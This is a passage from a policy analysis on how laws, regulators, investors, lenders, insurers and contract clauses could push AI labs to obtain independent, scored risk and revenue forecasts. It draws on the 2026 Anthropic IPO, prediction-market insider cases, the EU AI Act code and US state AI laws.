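The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A parallel section of the U.S. Code has the same exclusion. The law professor Amanda Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor*, is not surprised that companies going public do not share their projections.

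In August 2026 Reuters reported that bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic on its expected 2028 revenue of $190-200 billion. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, attributed the figure to two unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. It was about four times the $47 billion annual pace that Anthropic had reported in May. A forecast that circulates this way can influence the share price even though the company doesn't have to defend it in public and nobody outside can examine the assumptions.

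Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, so the SEC's review is no substitute for an independent forecast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about 17 years of revenue at May's pace but only about four at the pace projected for 2028. He also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement. An investor in Anthropic was therefore relying heavily on forecasts of revenue and of AI's effect on AI research, two of the hardest to make.

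Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The safe harbour can therefore cover the company's later forecasts, but not those it made in connection with the offering. The same rules apply to SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June and said it had not decided on the timing. It had not yet publicly disclosed when it expected to make a profit (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A developer that stays private does not get the statutory safe harbour, but under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine courts can still excuse a forecast that came with adequate warnings and no intent to deceive. The doctrine is open to both public and private companies (Venable, *Forward-Looking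 Statements*, 2024).

Both defences reward warnings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A lawyer has good reasons to add another warning and few to attach a probability to it. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a statement that something "could" happen, and a company that warns of every danger can never be shown to have missed one. A lab that wants to judge its forecasters has to ask for a number, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event occurred. Even a rating of "low" needs a stated range of probabilities.

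The SEC may loosen a different set of rules, which limit what a company can say while it prepares to go public. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that he would welcome reform, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Looser rules could lead companies to publish more forecasts. The statute also lets the SEC extend the safe harbour to IPOs by rule, a separate step that would give companies less to fear if their forecasts were too optimistic.

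Securities law is a weak check on safety forecasts. It protects people who trade a company's shares, so a family harmed by a model has no claim under it just because the lab underestimated the danger. The safe harbour covers forward-looking statements, such as a plan to release a model by June. It may not cover many safety claims, because a statement that a model has not crossed a capability threshold is about the present.

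### Insiders who place bets

Prediction markets reward accuracy without the lab having to pay a bonus, but employees who trade on confidential information may be committing a crime. US authorities arrested a Google engineer in May 2026. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that he is accused of using internal data on what people were searching for to make more than 1 million dollars on the betting site Polymarket. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

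The law's reach is uncertain. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* think the case may clarify whether US agencies can police foreign trading on prediction markets.

One argument for letting insiders bet is that their trades move the price towards the truth, and everyone else can see the price. Tarek Mansour, who runs the prediction market Kalshi, argues that transparent trading also helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He earns his living from such trading, though he may be right that a public record makes suspicious bets easier to trace. But tracing them afterwards does not correct a launch decision that relied on a distorted estimate.

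For a lab, the larger problem is that a bet gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Suppose an employee who helps to assess a model holds 100,000 contracts that each pay 1 dollar if the lab releases it by June. Approval is worth 100,000 dollars to that person. In the case of the 30 percent risk, the lab would need a bonus scale of 2.5 million dollars to keep that person's report honest. An employee who bets against a release by June has the opposite incentive, and may be able to cause the delay by reporting a problem that isn't there.

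Outside reviewers can also bet on the organisations they review. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies that the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026). An AI evaluator who holds no shares in a lab, and has promised never to work for one, could still bet on the date of its next launch. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore need to ban such bets explicitly, for the lab's own staff as well as for outsiders. A lab that wants the information a market can collect can run an internal one with prizes too small to influence anyone's report, and bar the people who assess or approve a launch from trading on it.

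## Who can compel a lab to use independent forecasts

A lab that uses independent forecasts voluntarily can stop using them, unless someone with power over it objects. Legislators, regulators, investors, lenders and insurers all have some of that power. But as of December 2026, none of the main AI laws requires an independent forecast. They mostly require a lab to publish a safety plan and follow it, and one state also requires an outside auditor to check that the lab followed its plan.

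### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act places four duties on developers of the most advanced models, but none of these duties mentions a forecast. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that offers developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter divides each major risk into capability tiers. A developer that signs must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions. A lab needs this kind of forecast to schedule its safeguards, but the lab makes it itself,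 and nothing in the chapter requires an outsider to check the date or anyone to score it afterwards.

The chapter requires signatories to let independent evaluators test a model's dangerous abilities before release. The evaluators must not depend on the lab for money, operations or management, and the lab must not control their conclusions. This is a demanding definition of independence, although the lab still selects the evaluators. They measure what the finished model can do rather than making the forecast.

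The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A lab can skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few qualified people have no ties to a lab, the second exception could apply often.

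Other parts of the chapter come closer to what Flyvbjerg recommends. A lab has to leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A lab that kept a record of its past errors could turn this requirement into a reference class correction. The chapter also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume adequate, in which the executive in charge of risk assessment has no responsibility for research or products but may still own shares and report to the chief executive. A lab can also express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which nobody can score for accuracy.

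The lab must give the EU's AI Office its full report by the day of the launch, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the lab is acting in good faith. The office therefore receives the estimate too late to influence the launch decision, though it can still intervene afterwards.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter also urged the AI Office to create a unit to study where the technology is heading, because "it is nobody's job" there to do so. Such a unit would give the Commission its own forecast to compare with the labs' estimates, and earlier warning of the models it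 will have to supervise.

### State laws and the White House accord

California passed the first of three similar state laws. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, gives the enactment date as September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill set no standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks. A lab could therefore comply by explaining that its launch team estimates them.

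In July 2025, a second California Assembly analysis described amendments to the bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols, and the final act does not require them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, though a developer could report that it used none. It also creates a state office that may consider further reporting requirements. The office could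 perhaps require labs to publish dated forecasts, but it is less clear whether the office could decide who makes them.

Illinois is the only state that requires AI developers to undergo an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on July 6 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material departures from the law's requirements.

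The audit checks whether a lab complied with its own framework. If the framework says that three employees will estimate the risk of a launch, the auditor checks that three employees did. The auditor does not have to make a second estimate or judge whether the first was too low. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also describes the new duty as an annual compliance audit.

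The terms of appointment remove some of the auditor's stake in the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds. But the lab chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another the next year, much as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

| Law or agreement | Starts | Estimate the lab must supply | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
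|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Under the code, when it will pass its highest risk tier | Under the code, tests of the model, with two exceptions | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Summary of its own risk assessments | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Summary of its own risk assessments | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
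| Illinois SB 315 | Registration January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 | Summary of its own risk assessments | Yearly compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, auditors due by December 31 | None reported | Outside auditor | None, since it is voluntary |

For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The state fines are so small that a large lab could treat them as a cost of business, though a public lawsuit by an attorney general could do more damage.

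All three states can still penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise to use independent forecasts becomes enforceable if a lab writes it into its framework. From 2028, the Illinois auditor would also have to check it. The lab could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The other rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". This is stricter than the federal safe harbour for company forecasts, which protects sincere predictions even if they are unreasonable. Under the state laws, a lab could be liable if it sincerely but unreasonably tells the public its model is safe. This gives labs a reason to commission independent estimates, which would help them show that their statements were reasonable.

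The White House accord, which President Trump and the companies signed on September 29, 2026, includes a promise to hire auditors, but no law enforces it. On December 3, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The Reuters article does not mention forecasts.

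The accord's timetable is also far shorter than the one California considered. The California committee thought AI auditing would need until 2030 to grow, but six of the largest companies are now all hiring auditors at the same time. They may well turn to general accounting firms, which know how to audit controls but have little experience estimating what a model could do.

Governments could gain a lot from requiring independent forecasts, because they would have to deal with any disaster. But they also compete for the labs' data centres and jobs. A legislature can reduce this conflict of interest by writing the requirement into law before any particular project is up for approval.

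### Boards and investors

A company's directors can commission an outside forecast under existing law. In the United States, federal rules give the audit committee of a listed company, whose members must be independent of management, the power to hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026, so their audit committees have this power. It covers advice the committee needs for its duties, which include financial reporting. A forecast of revenue or computing costs fits those duties more easily than a forecast of biological risk.

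Directors also gain some legal protection by asking for independent forecasts. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that regularly receives an outside estimate of the company's main risks is much better placed to defend itself against such a claim. However, the law requires only a good-faith effort to monitor, so a board can meet its duty even if the forecast is poor.

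Shareholders in a listed company can vote out directors or propose that the company commission forecasts, though such proposals are usually advisory. Shareholders' influence also depends on how the founders have divided the votes.

Private investors seem to have more power, since a lab needs their money and they can withhold it until they see a forecast. When many investors want to buy, though, each has little reason to insist. Suppose an investor can put 100 million dollars into a lab and sees a 10 percent chance of getting back 30 times the money and a 90 percent chance of losing it all. The expected payoff is 300 million dollars, which is an expected profit of 200 million.

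Suppose an independent forecast would change the 10 percent to either 5 or 15. Even at 5 percent, the expected payoff is 150 million, so the investor would still buy. The forecast is worth nothing to this investor because it cannot change the decision. If asking for it creates a 10 percent chance that the lab will give the place to a less demanding investor, asking costs 20 million in expected profit.

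Existing shareholders also benefit from optimistic forecasts, and each investor would rather use a sober one that somebody else has paid for.

Investors would demand more if money became scarce, because a lab could no longer replace an investor who asked for an independent forecast. The largest investor in a round could also make one shared forecast a condition of the deal, so that no investor would lose a place by requesting one. Labs might even publish independent forecasts voluntarily. If a lab with good prospects did so, investors would wonder why its rivals had not, and the next-best lab would then have a reason to publish too. This fails if a lab can commission a forecast in secret and withhold a bad one, so the lab would have to announce the forecast before seeing the result.

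Private money alone is not enough, as the inflated forecasts for privately funded railways showed.

### Lenders, insurers and grant-makers

Lenders have a better reason to pay for a forecast because they lose money if the borrower fails but earn no more if it succeeds greatly. Suppose a bank can lend 100 million dollars for a year at 10 percent interest, and would lose 60 million if the borrower defaulted. If the chance of default is 10 percent, the bank expects to earn 3 million. Now suppose a forecast would show that the true chance is either 2 percent or 18 percent, with equal likelihood. At 2 percent the bank would expect to earn 8.6 million. At 18 percent it would expect to lose 2.6 million and would refuse the loan. With the forecast, the bank would lend half the time and earn 4.3 million on average, which is 1.3 million more than without it. The forecast is worth that much to the bank,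 while a more uncertain forecast of a much larger return was worth nothing to the investor.

Independent review is routine in project finance, where a company separate from the sponsor owns a power station or data centre and repays its loans out of the project's income. If the project fails, the lenders usually cannot claim the sponsor's other assets, so before lending they appoint an independent engineer to examine the design, budget and schedule. During construction, the engineer typically has to confirm progress before the lenders release each instalment. The borrower normally pays the fee, but the engineer reports to the lenders, who can refuse to lend if they distrust the report.

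A lab's lenders can demand the same review of a data centre's cost and completion date. If the lab is the tenant, they may also need a forecast of its revenue, because repayment then depends on its ability to pay rent. If a wealthy cloud company guarantees the rent, the lenders have much less reason to care whether that forecast is right. They also have little reason to pay for an estimate of harm to the public unless that harm could stop the borrower from repaying.

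Insurers have to price harm directly. An insurer can refuse cover, raise the premium or require an inspection, and it gains from an accurate estimate because if it underestimates the risk, its premiums will not cover its claims. Suppose a policy pays at most 500 million dollars. The expected yearly cost of a maximum claim is 5 million dollars if its chance is 1 percent and 25 million if its chance is 5 percent. That difference gives the insurer a good reason to hire a forecaster.

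But the premium may be too small to influence a lab with billions in revenue. If an accident caused 20 billion dollars of damage, the insurer would pay only 2.5 percent of it, and it has no financial reason to study the rest. A lab that dislikes the inspection can also go uninsured, since neither Illinois's nor New York's AI law requires insurance. Federal law does require American nuclear plants to carry liability insurance. A similar rule for AI would give insurers far more influence over labs, especially if it set a high minimum for coverage.

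Grant-makers have the least power over a large lab, which does not need their money. They have more influence over forecasters. A foundation could fund the training of specialists, pay their salaries while they are barred from taking lab jobs, or require the evaluators it supports to publish dated probabilities. It would gain better evidence for its own decisions. A foundation with strong views on AI risk, however, would need to guarantee the money whatever the forecasters concluded. Governments can also put pressure on labs by refusing to buy a model without an independent estimate of its risks.

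### When one lab acts alone

A lab that adopts realistic forecasts before its rivals could raise less money or launch later than they do, much as cities that submit honest estimates miss out on national railway funds.

Suppose two labs are deciding whether to wait a month for an independent risk forecast. A lab that gets a month ahead takes $300 million in sales from the other. Waiting prevents accidents that would cost the lab itself $100 million on average. If both wait, each gains $100 million. If only one waits, it has a net loss of $200 million and its rival gains $300 million. Each lab does better by not waiting, whatever the other does, so neither waits and both miss the $100 million gain.

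The result depends heavily on how long the forecast delays the launch. If the delay were only a week, a lab that waited alone would lose about 75 million in sales and still gain 100 million in safety, so it would be better off waiting even if its rival did not. The European code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outsiders can work while the lab runs its own tests. A lab that gives them early access can avoid most of the delay. The disadvantage of a sober revenue forecast is harder to avoid, because investors compare the forecast directly with a rival's more exciting one.

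Some labs' safety policies also include clauses that let them argue from marginal risk when a competitor has already released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in July 2026, the EU's AI Office told companies that had signed the code to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. An independent forecaster would be useful here because a lab that wants to launch has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its rival's model is.

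### A shared forecasting body

If a single body made forecasts for every lab, no lab could gain an advantage by choosing a more optimistic forecaster. The body could also learn from all the labs' past errors, and notice when one lab's estimate of a common trend differed from the rest. The European code already allows labs to base their forecast dates on surveys and on estimates made with other developers. Illinois and New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. If either state required labs to obtain independent forecasts, it could pay for them with the same kind of levy.

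A shared body can give every lab the same wrong forecast. Several competing teams would at least reveal where they disagree. The body could therefore appoint and pay two or three teams per question and publish all their answers.

Companies that cooperate on forecasts also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, and Sam Altman had replied, in effect, that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption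 but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk depends on what the labs share and what they agree to do. A joint promise to delay every launch that the body rates as risky looks like an agreement to restrict output. Each lab would be much safer sending its data privately to the body, receiving its own forecast and deciding alone whether to launch. The body would also have to keep each lab's launch dates, prices and computing plans from its competitors.

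From 1996, American regulators generally treated a survey of health-care companies as safe if an outside party ran it, the data were over three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. Other industries relied on the same test until regulators withdrew the guidance in 2023. A forecasting body for AI would struggle to meet this test, because there are few leading labs and data from three months ago can describe an outdated model.

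A legal duty largely avoids the problem, because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. This gives people who want a shared body a practical reason to prefer a statute to a voluntary pact.

### A clause and how to evade it

The duty itself fits in one sentence:

> The developer shall not commit to a covered project until a forecaster with no stake in its approval has published a numerical forecast and the developer's board has answered it in writing. The trustee shall appoint and pay the forecaster, and only the trustee may dismiss them.

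A legislature could put this clause into a statute, a lender or lead investor could put it into a contract, or a lab could add it to its own framework. The parties would need to name the trustee and list the covered projects and the questions to forecast. The board would still make the decision and could reject the forecast if it explained why.

A lab that only wants to appear compliant could do so in many ways, such as by filling in a template. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework, drawn mainly from the European code, with a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. Templates help careful labs avoid omissions, but a lab can also fill in a date without doing any forecasting, so the clause needs some definitions.

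| Compliance in form only | Wording that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Reserve the chips and sign up customers, then order the forecast | The lab commits when it makes the first promise that would be expensive to break |
| Describe a new model as a minor update | The trustee decides which projects are covered |
| Ask whether the model can cause a disaster alone, instead of whether it could help someone cause one | The contract fixes the questions, and the forecaster answers the original as well as any later version |
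| Give the forecaster summaries in place of test results | The forecaster gets the same access as the lab's risk staff and publishes a list of what was missing |
| Accept a rating of "low", or a range from 0.1 to 20 percent | Each question gets one probability, with the uncertainty explained separately |
| Order five forecasts and publish the most convenient | The trustee publishes every forecast |
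| Report that nobody qualified was available | Only the trustee can declare this, and the board has to say publicly that it is relying on the lab's own estimate |
| Answer every forecast with the same paragraph | A named director gives a different probability and the reasons for it |

The effect of the clause also depends on who can enforce it. If a lab breaks its own framework, a state attorney general can sue, but the first fine is at most $1 million and may come long after the launch. A lender can act sooner. If the clause is a condition of a construction loan, the lender can withhold the next instalment, say $500 million, until the board has responded to the forecast.
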